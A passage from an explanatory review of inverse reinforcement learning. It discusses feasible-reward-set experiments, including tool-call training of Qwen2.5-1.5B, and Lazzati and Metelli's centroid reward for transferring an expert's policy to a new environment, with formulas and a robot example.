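The first two rows matter most. Adding data from twenty weak specialists brought the feasible-set method close to a perfect score of 0, but barely improved maximum entropy, which assumed the same precision for every demonstrator. However, a constant reward would also score 0. The selection rule tends to avoid constant rewards, so the result is still encouraging, but training new agents and scoring them on the true reward would have been a better test.

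The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems that require one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. After training, Kim and colleagues measured how often the model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. The feasible-set method won 63.7 per cent of these comparisons with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with five. On average, it won 70.2 per cent, compared with 32.3 per cent for maximum entropy.

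The baseline again explains part of this. It was an answer with "unknown" in place of every tool, the same mistake the demonstrators made, so subtracting it from their answers leaves only the correct calls. Maximum entropy had no such baseline and learned to favour what the demonstrators wrote most often. The experiment shows that the method can exploit a well-chosen example of bad behaviour, but a less convenient baseline might help much less. The experiment also trained a score for how far each action falls short of the best one, instead of a separate reward.

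Lazzati and Metelli consider an observer who has demonstrations from an expert in one environment and needs a policy for another, with no baseline or other information. One option is to pick any feasible reward and hope it is the right one. Another is to choose the policy with the smallest loss under the worst feasible reward, but this can be very cautious and is hard to compute. They prefer the policy with the smallest average loss.

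Finding the policy with the lowest average loss only requires planning with the average reward (the centroid of the set). A policy's loss under a reward is the best possible return minus the policy's own return. The best possible return doesn't depend on the policy, and the policy's own return is linear in the reward, so minimising the average loss is the same as maximising the return under the average reward.

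The average depends on how much weight each reward gets. Giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 seems neutral, but it makes some policies more likely than others to be optimal before the observer has seen any data. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the values and losses that a reward produces, in such a way that every deterministic policy starts with the same weight. The centroid then has a simple form:

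| Model of the expert | Centroid, up to scale and a constant |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others, in states the expert visits |
| Entropy model | ln π(a\|s) |
| Boltzmann model | ln π(a\|s) minus the log-probability of the likeliest action in s |

(For an optimal expert, every action in an unvisited state gets 1 divided by the number of actions. The other two rows assume that the expert visits every state.)

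Computing these rewards requires only the expert's recorded trajectories. For an optimal expert, ln(n/δ)/p trajectories are enough to find the centroid exactly with probability 1 − δ, where n is the number of states the expert visits and p is the chance that a trajectory includes the rarest of them. If the expert visits 100 states and the rarest appears in 1 per cent of trajectories, about 760 trajectories are enough for 95 per cent confidence. Each trajectory must have at least as many steps as the environment has states, and the method works only when the states can be listed.

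If the behavioural model is right, planning with the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal for the true reward. In a new environment, the centroid mostly rewards repeating the expert's actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested the centroid in a grid where each arrow moved the agent in the opposite direction from before, and the agent still tended to press the arrows the expert had pressed.

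The same thing would happen to the robot. Its centroid gives a reward of 1 for pressing "move" in the workshop and "stay" in the dock. If someone rewires the controls so that "move" keeps the robot where it is and "stay" sends it to the other room, the robot will keep pressing "move" in the workshop and never reach the charger. An observer who assumed that the reward depends only on the room would have sent it to the dock.
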